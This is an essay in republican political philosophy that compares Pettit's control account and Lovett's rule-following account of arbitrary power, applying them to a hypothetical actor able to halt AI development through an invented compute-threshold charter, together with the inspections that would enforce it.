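# Control and Rule-Following Accounts of Arbitrary Power, Applied to an Actor That Alone Can Halt AI Development

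## What are arbitrary power and an actor that alone can halt AI?

In contemporary political philosophy, republicanism is the view that people are free when nobody holds arbitrary power over them. Republicans call this freedom non-domination, meaning the secure absence of domination. A person is dominated when another agent has arbitrary power to interfere with them, whether or not the agent ever uses it. This view of freedom has Roman roots and runs through Machiavelli, the English republicans of the seventeenth century and many of the American founders. Its modern form comes mostly from the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit.

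They oppose the view of freedom as non-interference, which Isaiah Berlin defended in his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". On Berlin's view, people are free to the extent that others leave their choices alone. The two views coincide in much of ordinary life but differ in cases where someone could interfere and doesn't.

### The kindly master and the neglected colony

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the two standard examples. In one, a well-meaning master mostly leaves his slaves alone, although the law lets him treat them as he pleases and he could start whipping them on a whim. Anyone who equates freedom with non-interference has to say that these slaves have a good deal of freedom, and more than the slaves of a cruel master. Republicans agree that they are better off than the cruel master's slaves but deny that they are freer.

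The other example is a colony whose people have no political rights. The imperial power governs it alone but, out of neglect, passes few laws. The colonists revolt, win, and set up their own government, which passes more laws. If freedom means non-interference, independence has made them less free. Joseph Priestley took a different view of the American colonies in 1769. He argued that the power that could compel the colonists to pay one penny could also compel them to pay their last.

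In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that an agent interferes in a person's choice when it removes an option, replaces it (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of these. Domination requires only the power to interfere more or less at will. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out at election time but lets the worker speak. The worker has latitude, but speaks by permission. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes an image of Pettit's that fits halting AI rather well: freedom requires open doors and no doorkeeper who can close one more or less without cost.

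### Why an unused power matters

Suppose one of the slaves learns his master's moods over the years and stays on his good side. The master comes to interfere rarely and predictably. On the non-interference view, the slave has become freer. A republican will say that he is no freer and has only become better at coping with a master.

Critics suspect this is a verbal dispute. William Paley suggested in 1785 that talk of non-domination is an obscure way of describing secure non-interference, and several recent philosophers agree. Pettit replies that there is more than one way to make interference unlikely, and republicans care which one a society picks. A master with an exceptionally sweet temper is unlikely to interfere, but he is still a master. Improving his character does not change that, so the remedy is to reduce his power or his subjects' dependence on him.

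A harder objection is that too many people would count as dominated, since strong people could overpower weak ones and carers could harm those in their care. Marilyn Friedman therefore proposed to count only actual or attempted interference. But then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) points out, a woman who escapes her husband's violence by constantly placating him would no longer count as dominated. Ian Shapiro offers a different counterexample to the view that the ability to interfere is enough for domination. A playground bully could beat up any smaller child, but everyone knows he beats up only black children. It sounds odd to say that he dominates the white children just as much. The example is damaging if domination is the only wrong in that playground, but a republican can reply that fear and actual beatings are separate wrongs which the black children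 also suffer, while the white children's safety still depends on the bully's preferences.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny accuses republicans of worrying about what happens in merely imaginary worlds. Pettit replies by distinguishing the possibility *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, given what that agent is and its relation to you, from the possibility *that* some agent will one day gain such a power. Someone already under the power can object both to the likelihood of interference and to being at another's mercy, and the second complaint remains however small the likelihood gets. If you only might come under the power, you have just a risk to weigh. Without this distinction, everyone would count as dominated all the time, since any group of people could in principle band together against anybody.

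### What "arbitrary" means

Republican theorists don't use "arbitrary" in its everyday sense of random or unreasonable. A slave who has learned his master's habits can largely predict what his master will do, but he is no freer for it. Nor does the word mean "discretionary". Congress leaves the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, considerable room for choice, and this need not reduce anyone's freedom so long as the bank answers to publicly understood goals.

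Power is arbitrary when nothing suitable checks it, even if its holder uses it justly. The most common misreading is that "arbitrary" means unjust. To prevent it, Pettit distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference, which lacks a suitable check, from a power of arbitrary interference, where "arbitrary" evaluates how someone uses the power. An absolute monarch who jails only people who deserve jail interferes justly but still holds arbitrary power. Conversely, a judge whom the law tightly constrains may still hand down a foolish sentence.

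One reason to keep the term "arbitrary power" descriptive is that if it meant unjust power by definition, nobody could tell who was free without first settling what justice requires, and a theory of freedom would become a theory of everything good. A descriptive definition still allows moral judgment. For example, one can define plagiarism as passing off another's work as one's own, without using a moral term, and also hold that it is always wrong.

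### The halting actor

The halting actor is a hypothetical state, company or other body that alone could stop AI development anywhere in the world.

The idea of an actor that alone can halt AI comes from an argument about AI safety in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that two years after the first group to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad abilities at or above the human level) could destroy the world, five other groups could too. The first group would therefore have to use its system for a "pivotal act" that prevents anyone else from building an AGI that escapes human aims and destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He says he does not advocate this and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power needed. He also argues that no gentle act would suffice, because nothing able to stop every other developer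 is weak enough to be safe for that reason alone.

Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, objected to planning for a pivotal act. Critch argued that a laboratory that meant to shut down its rivals by sabotage or threats would alienate other institutions, breed distrust among its own staff, and feel pressure to act rashly before anyone could stop it. Rivals who learned of the plan would race harder and fear for their safety. Critch accepted that humanity should have the means to destroy hardware in an emergency, but did not want AI developers to prepare them. A follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), used "pivotal act" only for an action by a single agent and recommended a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each carry out a part. Critch's example was a worldwide network of devices for disabling rogue AI. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky asked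 who would run the network and how anyone could be sure that they would stay friendly.

Critch argues largely from consequences. A republican would object to the position the halting actor occupies, even if nobody raced, panicked or acted in haste. Yudkowsky's question applies as much to power shared by several actors as to power held by one.

No actor can halt AI development alone today. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Much of the technology for enforcing a halt is also missing. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judged that authorities could already track chip shipments through manufacturers, but that chips that report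 their own location lacked even working prototypes. Some proposals would give the parties to a treaty keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, hopes for a similar arrangement but assumes that signatories will not have it. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google asked for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026 and that President Trump rejected it. The companies would not have needed to ask if they could stop the field by themselves.

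In Pettit's terms, then, it is at most possible *that* a halting actor will appear. The thought experiment begins after it has, and it rests on three stipulations:

- The actor alone has the capacity to halt, so no rival can do the same or offer an escape.
- Its intentions are good. Nobody expects it to halt a project out of spite or greed, so any complaint that remains must be about the power itself.
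- It has publicly committed itself to rules. The version without rules, described below, drops this stipulation to give a baseline.

Pettit reserves the gravest complaint for power over the basic liberties, the choices that people need in order to flourish in their society. A power to stop AI development anywhere bears on what researchers may work on and what contracts people may enter, and both are close to items on his list of likely basic liberties. Halting a project also plainly removes an option, but training a very large AI model is hardly a basic liberty, and Pettit assumes that the domination of a company matters only through its effect on individuals. The effects on research and contracts are enough to make it worth testing whether republicans should object to this power, though they leave open how grave the domination would be.

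### An invented charter

To have something definite to argue about, suppose that the halting actor's rules take the form of a charter. The charter is invented, and no body has adopted it. It has four articles:

1. Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10^25 operations without a certificate.
2. Any project that passes a set of published tests receives a certificate.
3. The same rule applies to everyone, the actor included.
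4. Changes to the charter take effect only through a stated procedure.

A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and 10^25 is ten trillion trillion. The figure comes from the European Union's AI Act. Under the provision reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and class it as posing systemic risk, but the provision does not ban such models. It also requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, and the invented charter has an Article 4 for much the same reason.

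Other proposals set different thresholds. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train, would exceed their limit but need no certificate under the charter. The argument about domination does not depend on which threshold is wiser.

### Four versions of the actor

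The halting actor comes in four versions, which differ in the actor's relation to its rules. One case helps to tell them apart. A laboratory plans a run of 3 × 10^25 operations that meets every test in the charter. The actor, in good faith, comes to think the run is unwise and wants to stop it.

| Version | How the actor stands to its rules | Can it stop the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten | It has no rules and decides case by case | Yes, simply by deciding to |
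| Published | It has announced the charter but can ignore or change it | Yes, by ignoring or rewriting the charter |
| Enforced | It wrote the charter, and something it cannot override holds it to the text | No, unless the charter changes by the Article 4 procedure |
| Controlled | Something it cannot override holds it to a charter that those affected can make and change | No, unless those affected change the charter |

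The enforced actor differs from the published one in being subject to a binding rule, which is a rule it cannot ignore or change at will. A court's legal right to overrule the actor would not be enough to make a rule binding. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper about AI systems far more capable than their overseers, argues that an override on paper is insufficient when the people who hold it lack the practical capacity to use it. If the court ruled for the laboratory and the actor halted the run anyway, the actor would belong in the published row, whatever its charter said about courts.

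The enforced and controlled actors may work under identical charters and issue the same certificates. Both may also have some discretion, meaning room for choice after applying the rules, for instance in judging whether a borderline project has passed a test. They differ in who controls the rules. A laboratory subject to the enforced actor had no part in writing the charter and cannot change it.

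Pettit and the political theorist Frank Lovett disagree about when power is arbitrary. On Pettit's control account, power is non-arbitrary only if those subject to it control it. On Lovett's rule-following account, power is non-arbitrary if effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned reliably constrain it. Is the laboratory under the enforced actor still subject to arbitrary power if it holds a certificate that the actor cannot take away at will, but the actor alone wrote the rules?

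## When do people control the power they live under?

On Pettit's account, the certificate is not enough, because it protects the laboratory from the enforced actor's whims but gives the laboratory no control over the charter. Pettit has spent almost thirty years working out what such control consists of.

### From tracked interests to control

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit called interference arbitrary when nothing forces the interferer to track the interests of the person affected, as that person judges them. He called these interests "avowable", and in *The Determinacy of Republican Policy* (2006) he explained that he meant interests people are ready to avow, whether or not they ought to. A landlord who happens to want whatever his tenants want still has arbitrary power over them, because nothing forces him to track their interests.

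Pettit's 2006 article was a reply to Christopher McMahon, who took interference to be non-arbitrary when it has the right moral licence. On that reading, whatever a properly constituted government decides about a contested question is non-arbitrary because that government decided it, and republicans can never object. Pettit replied that a licence does not make a policy non-arbitrary. Whether anything forces a government to track its citizens' common interests is a question of fact, and a good procedure will tend to license a policy because the policy is already non-arbitrary. In the article he already described non-arbitrary interference as interference that the affected person controls, and he compared the interferer to the sailors who keep Ulysses tied to the mast.

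In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2012) argued that a coercive state need not dominate anyone if citizens share equally in controlling those in power, and he replaced his earlier term "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, gives Pettit's two reasons for the change. The first is that people often call an action arbitrary when it breaks established rules, but those rules may themselves go against the interests of the people who live under them. The second is that "arbitrary" is commonly misread as "unjust". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the new word as a clearer label for the same view. That seems right, but the first reason shows where Pettit disagrees with anyone who defines non-arbitrary power by rules. An actor could follow its charter exactly while the people subject to it had no control.

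It matters whether the halting actor is a government or a private body, because Pettit (2006) sets different standards for public and private interference. A government must be forced to track the interests that its citizens share, whereas a private party must track the interests of the particular person it interferes with. A company that could halt other people's projects would therefore have to track the interests of each researcher it stopped, and could not justify the halt by showing that it served everyone else.

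### Andrea's key

In Pettit's best-known illustration of control, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. On Friday evening she asks for it and he refuses.

Bob has interfered with her by removing the option of a drink that night. On the non-interference view, this makes her less free. Pettit denies that she is less free, because Bob is following her instructions. If she still wants the key on Saturday evening, she can have it.

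Two changes to the story show what Andrea's control depends on. Suppose first that Bob took the key unasked, out of concern for her, and set the twenty-four-hour rule himself. Andrea's evenings might go exactly as before, but Bob could change the twenty-four hours to a week whenever he liked. Now suppose that Andrea did set the terms, but Bob could keep the key for good and sticks to the terms only because it suits him. In both cases she is at his mercy. For Andrea to have control, Bob must interfere because she instructed him to; as Moen puts it, it cannot be a happy coincidence that he wants to do what she told him. She must also be able to make sure that he cannot interfere in any other way.

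Control on this account therefore requires that Andrea set the terms and that something hold Bob to them. The published halting actor meets neither condition, and the enforced actor meets only the second. The enforced actor resembles a Bob who took the key without being asked and then fitted a time lock he cannot open early, so Andrea can rely on the twenty-four-hour wait but did not choose it.

### From one person to a whole population

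States govern millions of people who never chose to give them that power. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) gives the example of handing a friend your passport to curb your impulsive weekend trips, then works through three ways in which a state differs from the friend.

Nobody chose to have states in the way you chose the arrangement with your friend. Pettit replies that the system of states is a legacy of history that no agent imposed, and that no state dares to give up its power for fear that others would take over its territory. The halting actor could not easily use this reply, because someone would have had to build or seize the power to halt AI, probably within living memory. The actor could still argue that it cannot safely give up the power, but only if AI is so dangerous that doing so would be disastrous. If it could safely step down, staying on would impose its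 own choice on everyone else.

The friend also has power over you alone, while the state has power over many people. You cannot expect to bind the state in ways that protect your interests at other people's expense, and if you demanded more control than they have, you would be seeking a dominating position over them. The most you can reasonably ask for is an equal share of control over it.

Finally, you set your friend's terms yourself, but a population will never agree unanimously on terms for its state. Pettit replaces unanimity with a system of influence that everyone can access equally and that produces constraints everyone is ready to accept.

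He rejects two more familiar answers. The first is consent. In ancient Rome, a foreigner might more or less willingly accept slavery in order to live in the city, but he was still a slave. A laboratory that freely signed the halting actor's charter would be in a similar position if the actor could rewrite it the next day. The second answer, which goes back to Rousseau, is that the people should command the state through their collective will. But people who are outvoted do not share that will, so the state may still dominate them. Control requires less than either. Nobody has to will the particular outcome, as long as everyone shares equally in constraining whoever decides.

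### Influence without control

A commentary on Pettit's theory published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes a man who stands in the middle of the road waving his arms. He distracts drivers and changes what they do, but he cannot direct them unless they recognise his signals as having meaning and authority. A police officer making the same gestures can direct them.

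Democracies can go wrong in the same way when politicians react to voters without moving policy in the direction voters want. The halting actor could do this even if it invited comments on its charter and took them all seriously. If laboratories complained, the actor might suspect them of hiding something and tighten the tests. If the public became alarmed, the actor might worry about panic and loosen them. Both groups would influence the tests, but neither would control them, because the actor would do the opposite of what each wanted.

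People control power only if they have influence that pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. In *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2013) adds that this influence must be individualised, unconditioned and efficacious.

Influence is *individualised* when each person has an equal share in it. Influence held by the people as a whole is not enough, since a majority could have plenty while a permanent minority had none. If only the five largest laboratories could amend the charter, they would control the halting actor, and smaller laboratories would be subject to the power of those five as well as that of the actor.

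People's control is *unconditioned* when it does not depend on the goodwill of the government or anyone else. In his 2019 chapter, Pettit shows why this matters by imagining a committee that governs a state and decides everything by appeal to considerations that all citizens regard as relevant, such as fairness and efficiency. Its decisions are acceptable to everyone in that sense, but the committee still dominates the citizens because nothing makes it decide that way. This changes only when others gain the means to make it increasingly hard for the committee to decide any other way.

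Moen objects that laws restraining the powerful work only if officials are willing to apply them, and officials stay willing only while social norms keep citizens vigilant. Those norms can change, so people still depend on one another's wills. Pettit accepts the need for vigilance. He has to reply that depending on very many people, none of whom can interfere alone, differs from depending on one agent who can. That reply is plausible for a country with a long habit of obeying its courts, but less reassuring for the halting actor, whose courts and citizens would be new to restraining this kind of power.

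Finally, the influence is *efficacious* when it is strong enough. Any workable system leaves officials some discretion, so Pettit needs a way to tell when they have too much.

### The tough-luck test

His test concerns the people who lose out from a decision. Suppose the state decides to build a prison near your house. If officials could have put it anywhere they liked, you may well resent the choice as a sign of hostility or indifference to people like you. But if you share equally in controlling the system that made the decision, and it constrains officials tightly enough, you have reason to see the decision as tough luck, like a natural accident.

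In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit makes clear that the test concerns what people have reason to think, which may differ from what they do think. Neighbours who are convinced that officials were hostile to them may be mistaken. The system can pass even if some officials were hostile, provided that it would have produced the prison anyway when working properly. The neighbours are also free to keep campaigning against the prison after they lose.

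Suppose a laboratory learns, a week before its run, that the charter's threshold has dropped and that it now needs a certificate it cannot get in time. Under the published actor, which can rewrite the charter at will, the laboratory has good reason to suspect that somebody wanted it stopped. Under the controlled actor, the threshold fell because those affected, including the laboratory, lowered it through a procedure in which they had equal shares. The laboratory may think the change foolish, but it is in the same position as a voter whose side lost.

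The test works less well when a rule affects very few people. If a government raises income tax, millions pay, so nobody need suspect a grudge. A computing threshold applies to only a few developers, and it might be set so that it applies to just one. That developer then has to ask whether a properly working system would have chosen the same threshold without any hostility, and there may be no good way to find out. The halting actor would therefore need to give public reasons for its thresholds even more than a tax authority does for its rates.

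### Three powers of a state

Pettit's 2026 paper also distinguishes three ways a state might dominate its citizens. A state has *corralling* power if it can force people to live within its jurisdiction or stop them from leaving. It has *discriminatory* power if it can deal with any individual as it likes, without having to treat like cases alike. It has *discretionary* power if it can choose as it likes which laws to impose on everyone.

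Pettit thinks the first of these is fairly easy to remove. Everyone has to live under some state, but that is nobody's doing, and citizens can uphold a constitutional guarantee that they may leave their own. The case of the halting actor is harder because its power reaches everywhere. It need not stop anyone from leaving, but a developer could escape its power only by giving up her work, so a right to leave would be worthless to her if she wanted to continue. The charter could not change this, because an actor that developers could escape by moving could not halt AI development.

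Pettit relies on rule-of-law constraints to guard against discriminatory power. Laws should be general in form and fairly stable, officials should interpret them uniformly, and people should be able to know, understand and follow them. He adds that such constraints may work only if the constitution divides power, at least by making the judiciary independent. The invented charter has several of these features, and if something other than the actor enforces it, the actor cannot single out one laboratory.

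Rule-of-law constraints govern the form of a law and how officials apply it, but laws with very different contents can meet them, so they don't determine what the charter's author puts in it. Suppose that Article 1 had required a certificate for any run above 10^20 operations, and that no project could pass the tests. The charter would still be general, public, stable and the same for everyone, but it would stop almost all serious AI development. According to Pettit, a state that can impose one uniform pattern of laws or another, regardless of what its citizens think, may still have a high degree of arbitrary power over them.

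Pettit would add popular control over the choice of laws. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) describes three forms of it. *Selectional* control covers elections and the supervised appointment of officials. *Contestatory* control lets people challenge the government in the courts, the media and the streets. *Disciplinary* control includes the rule of law, checks and balances, entrenched rights and a requirement to justify decisions by reasons that all sides consider relevant. Disciplinary measures limit the government's power, while the other two forms give the people power over the government. Critics object that a people with this much power would itself dominate individuals, which Pettit denies.

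Rules therefore matter in Pettit's theory because they make officials easier to control, which reduces domination. In a keynote handout for the Royal Society of New South Wales, Pettit (2024) points out that if citizens control a constitution through its amendment procedures, they gain some derived control over every measure it imposes. Article 3 of the charter could thus be a means of popular control under the controlled actor but only a self-chosen limit under the enforced actor, even with identical wording.

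Control also doesn't require a vote on every decision. Pettit would rather have courts, statistical offices and the bodies that set interest rates appointed than elected, because elections would tempt them to please particular groups. He would require them to work transparently, to a clear brief, within a framework that the people can amend. He would make some parts of that framework hard to amend, perhaps by requiring a supermajority in a referendum, so that no group could use an amendment to shut others out. On this model, a halting actor could be an expert body whose engineers decide whether a project has passed a test, so long as those affected could change the tests.

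Pettit considers a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and is designed to do all that citizens might wish, which might seem a simpler way to remove human will from government. He doubts that the robot could keep the law up to date with new technology and with people's changing sense of their own interests. Even if it could, later generations would live under the will of those who installed it, unless they could decide whether to keep it. The same complaint would apply to a charter that nobody could amend.

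### Is training a frontier model a basic liberty?

A person can be dominated in some choices without being a dominated person. Pettit reserves the second description for cases of power over the basic liberties, because people who are not secure in those liberties lack the standing of a free person among others.

In Pettit's account, a basic liberty must be a choice that everyone can exercise at the same time, which rules out driving on whichever side of the road you like. It must also keep its appeal when many people exercise it. Addressing a meeting whenever you wish fails this condition because nobody would enjoy it if everyone did it at once. Moen reports a further condition from *On the People's Terms*, that people in the society widely regard the choice as important in the lives of normal people. Pettit's lists include freedom of thought, speech, religion, association and movement, the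 freedom to own and trade property under accepted rules, and the freedom to change jobs. He expects the lists to vary with culture and technology.

Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, meets these conditions poorly. An AI chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what a leading chip of 2023 managed in practice, would need almost 800 years to complete a run of 10^25 operations. Ten thousand of these chips would need about a month, and there are nowhere near enough chips for everybody to do this. Scarcity may not be decisive, since Pettit thinks that everyone can have the liberty to travel although only the rich have private planes. But much of the appeal of a frontier model is that it is ahead of the others, and not everyone can be ahead. Training one is also not an important part of most people's lives.

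A defender of the laboratories could answer that people who train AI are exercising liberties on the list when they pool their property, make contracts, choose an occupation and work out ideas together. Pettit accepts this kind of argument in general. For him, the liberty to communicate includes the liberty to convey any particular message, provided that conveying it is consistent with everyone's basic liberties overall. Some hate speech does not meet this condition.

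For AI, whether training is protected depends nearly entirely on that proviso. If frontier training endangers everyone's life, it is no more protected than target practice in a crowded street. If it is safe, stopping it interferes with several basic liberties at once. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about whether training is a protected liberty, and the theory cannot settle the question. Pettit leaves it to each society to specify its basic liberties in its own laws and norms. If the actor that can halt AI development wrote its own charter, it would settle part of that specification for every society, which is itself a considerable power over people's basic liberties.

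### Inspections

Enforcing a halt raises a clearer problem than the halt itself. To stop a training run, the actor first has to find it. Inspecting a large data centre interferes with a company's property but hardly with anyone's life. Reading researchers' messages, searching their homes, or restricting what they publish and whom they work with would interfere with liberties on all of Pettit's lists.

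How widely inspectors would have to search depends on the threshold. At 10^25 operations, they could concentrate on sites with thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring at 10^22 operations, a run that ten of the 2023 chips could complete in about a month. A university department or a small firm could easily house ten chips, so an actor determined to rule out unapproved runs of that size would need to be able to inspect almost anywhere.

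Pettit sees no need to protect people against interference that places only a trivial burden on them, and inspection through a chip that reports its own location might be that minor. His measure of adequate protection is the "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. A researcher whose home the actor could search at will would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with its inspectors, so she would fail the test even if no inspector ever came.

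### Who is subject to the halting actor?

Individual AI developers, rather than their companies, are the obvious example of people who live under the actor's power. The actor can stop them from doing the work they have chosen, and by threatening a halt it could also influence what they say and whom they work with.

Users are a less clear case. For Pettit, interference has to affect an option in somebody's choice. A halt on development leaves existing models running, and a model that nobody has trained is not yet an option. A patient who hopes that some future system will find a cure for her disease has a great deal at stake in the actor's decision, but the actor has not interfered in any choice now open to her, just as a government does not when it cancels a research programme. This may seem too narrow a view of power, and it means that a halt would affect many more people than the actor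 could dominate. If the actor could also switch off models already in use, anyone who relied on one to earn a living or to communicate would be subject to the actor's power in the ordinary sense.

The power to inspect could extend to everyone, including people who have never used AI. If the actor may search any building for chips, anyone who lives in a building is subject to that power. Pettit holds that people can be dominated without knowing it, but that the dominating agent must be aware of its power. On this view, a halting actor that kept its existence secret would still dominate people who had never heard of it. A chip supplier that could stop the whole field would not dominate anyone until it realised it could.

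Everyone also depends on the actor because it might decide not to halt a project that endangers them. Leaving a danger in place is not interference, so this is not domination by the actor. Pettit does recognise complaints against a bystander who could put things right, and people could make such a complaint against an actor that did nothing. They might also have a complaint of domination against the developers. Pettit counts the ability to treat other people's interests with negligent indifference as a form of dominating power, and a laboratory that could run a catastrophic risk without asking anyone would have that power. Removing the actor's power to halt would free the laboratory from one source of domination, but it might leave everyone else dominated by the laboratory.

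## When are publicly known rules enough?

On Lovett's account, a laboratory that holds a certificate under the enforced actor may not be subject to arbitrary power, even though the actor alone wrote the charter. Whether power is arbitrary depends, for Lovett, on how firmly public rules constrain the power-holder, not on who wrote them, though authorship matters for other reasons.

Lovett first set out this account in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010). In *What counts as arbitrary power?* (2012), he defended it against Pettit and argued that republicans should understand arbitrariness procedurally, not substantively. A procedural account requires rules that constrain a power, while a substantive account requires something more, such as a guarantee that the power follows the interests or the will of the people under it. Lovett revised parts of his theory in *The Well-Ordered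 Republic* (2022), in ways that affect what he could say about an actor that writes its own charter.

### What the definition requires

Lovett defines power as non-arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals reliably control it and are common knowledge among everyone concerned. Arbitrariness is therefore a matter of degree, and a modest reform can reduce domination without ending it.

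A rule specifies what a power-holder must or must not do. Article 2 of the invented charter is a rule, because it obliges the actor to certify any project that passes the tests. A procedure specifies how the power-holder must do something, as Article 4 does for amendments. A goal specifies what the power is for and leaves the power-holder to work out how to pursue it. The charter currently has no stated goal.

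A constraint is *effective* if it makes a difference to what the power-holder can do. Passing a law does not guarantee this. In *Republican Freedom and the Rule of Law*, Christian List (2005) gives the example of a street where theft is common although the law forbids it. The law becomes effective when police begin regular patrols and catch thieves on the spot, even though its wording has not changed. Like the law before the patrols, the published actor's charter makes no difference to what the actor can do.

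A constraint can be effective without making interference physically impossible. A parent will always be strong enough to hurt a small child, but the law can make abuse risky by penalizing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lovett later described such sanctions as helping to make would-be abusers "ignorable". A laboratory could ignore the halting actor in this sense if the actor would predictably lose more from a wrongful halt than it could gain.

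A constraint is *reliable* if it would survive a wide range of changes in the circumstances. Lovett's article on republicanism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes this condition. For example, if the certificate would still arrive after the actor got a new director who disliked the laboratory, or after the laboratory criticised the actor in public, the constraint is reliable to that extent. No constraint would survive every change, since a coup could abolish any court, and the definition does not specify exactly how wide the range must be.

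The actor's own good intentions fail the test, because the test includes imagining that the actor changes its mind. In 2010 Lovett denied that self-restraint by the powerful could even reduce domination. Lovett can accept that a published charter helps laboratories to plan and still deny that it makes anyone freer, just as a slave who learns his master's moods is better off but no freer. Publication might still help constrain the actor, because outsiders who can read the charter can see when the actor breaks it, and customers or governments may then punish it. In that case the constraint comes from those outsiders and is only as strong as their power over the actor.

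If a halting actor's inspectors followed a secret manual that a secret tribunal strictly enforced, rules would govern everything they did. But a laboratory could not tell a lawful halt from a spiteful one, or object to a breach it could not notice. Lovett therefore requires the rules to be *common knowledge* among everyone concerned, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. If inspectors may search any building for chips, even people who have never taken an interest in AI need to know the rules for searches.

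Publication alone therefore satisfies one part of the definition, and enforcement in secret satisfies another. Lovett's account requires both.

The philosopher Christopher McCammon offers an explanation of why such rules reduce domination even when nobody subject to them had a vote. Suppose one man may harass another however he likes, until their society adopts a public and reliably enforced rule that the harasser may put his victim in the stocks but never whip him. The rule is cruel and the victim had no say in it, but whether he is whipped no longer depends only on what the harasser thinks he has reason to do. McCammon would say that the harasser's power has become less "deliberatively isolated".

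### Freedom that holds in every situation

List gives a formal account of the rule of law that helps make "reliably" more precise. It uses possible worlds, which are ways things could go. Let *P* be the statement that every project that passes the tests receives a certificate. A law requiring this has the form O*P*, meaning that *P* is true in every world the law permits. A fact about how society works has the form □*P*, meaning that *P* is true in every world possible under existing social conditions. The rule of law exists when O*P* is matched by □*P*. Adopting the charter is enough for O*P*, but □*P* requires institutions that leave the actor no way to refuse a certificate to a project that passes.

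List then distinguishes a person's *capability set*, which contains the options open to them in a particular world, from their *rights set*, which contains only the options open to them in all the relevant possible worlds. He compares a rich dictatorship, whose ruler generously allows his subjects many options, with a poor republic that guarantees its citizens fewer. The dictator's subjects have large capability sets but empty rights sets, while all of the republic's citizens' options are in their rights sets.

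The same comparison works for the halting actor. Suppose a laboratory is considering three training runs. The "small" run takes 10^24 operations and needs no certificate. The "passing" run takes 3 × 10^25 operations and passes every test. The "failing" run is the same size as the passing run and narrowly fails one test.

| Situation | Runs open under the published actor | Runs open under the enforced actor |
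|---|---|---|
| The actor likes the laboratory | Small, passing, failing | Small, passing |
| The actor distrusts the laboratory | Small | Small, passing |
| New leaders fear all AI | None | Small, passing |
| **Open in all three situations** | **None** | **Small, passing** |

If the actor happens to like the laboratory, the laboratory can do more under the published actor, which can overlook the failed test, than under the enforced actor, which cannot. But the laboratory can count on two runs under the enforced actor and on none under the published one. List calls the size of the capability set the scope of freedom, and its stability across possible worlds the robustness of freedom. He expects liberals who face this trade-off to favour scope and republicans to favour robustness.

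The trade-off also appears in ordinary policy. In good times, a society with low taxes and a strong culture of charity might give poor people more options than a welfare state would, especially if state provision discourages giving, but only the welfare state guarantees them any support.

Robustness has greater drawbacks when several people want guarantees at once. List shows this by adapting a theorem of the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose that a cautious laboratory, a bold laboratory or neither will train a powerful model. The cautious laboratory would most like nobody to train it, but would rather train it than let the bold one do so. The bold laboratory would most like the cautious one to train it and share the result, but would rather train it than have no model. If each laboratory is guaranteed the choice between training the model itself and leaving it untrained, the cautious one abstains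 and the bold one goes ahead, although both would have preferred the cautious one to train it.

Sen's theorem generalises the problem. If people may have any combination of preferences, no constitution can guarantee even two people a choice of this kind and also guarantee to respect preferences that everybody shares. List doubts that making the combinations that cause this conflict unlikely would satisfy republicans, who want freedom to be secure whatever others prefer. He concludes that a society that insists on maximum robustness may be able to guarantee people very little.

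List deliberately sets aside the question of which interference counts as non-arbitrary, so his model does not show whether Lovett or Pettit is right. If the controlled actor worked under the same charter as the enforced actor, their columns in the table would match.

The result also depends on which situations the table includes. List counts only the worlds that share existing social conditions, so if the charter's enforcer is one of those conditions, a row in which it collapses does not belong in the table. Adding that row could remove the enforced actor's guarantee too. Leaving it out is reasonable in a country with old and stable courts, but much less clearly so for an actor with sole power over a whole technology.

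### Discretion and the Federal Reserve

No set of rules can cover every case, so somebody will always have to use judgment. Lovett does not think this defeats his account, because goals can constrain power where detailed rules cannot.

Lovett's example is the Federal Reserve. Congress has directed the bank to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, and the law limits the tools it may use. Within those limits, its officials decide when to raise or lower rates. Economists often disagree with their decisions, which affect millions of borrowers. On his account, this discretion leaves people's freedom intact so long as the bank answers to a shared public understanding of both its goals and its permitted means. If officials cut rates to help a president win re-election, they would depart from those goals. Critics could point this out, and someone would need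 the power to hold the officials to account.

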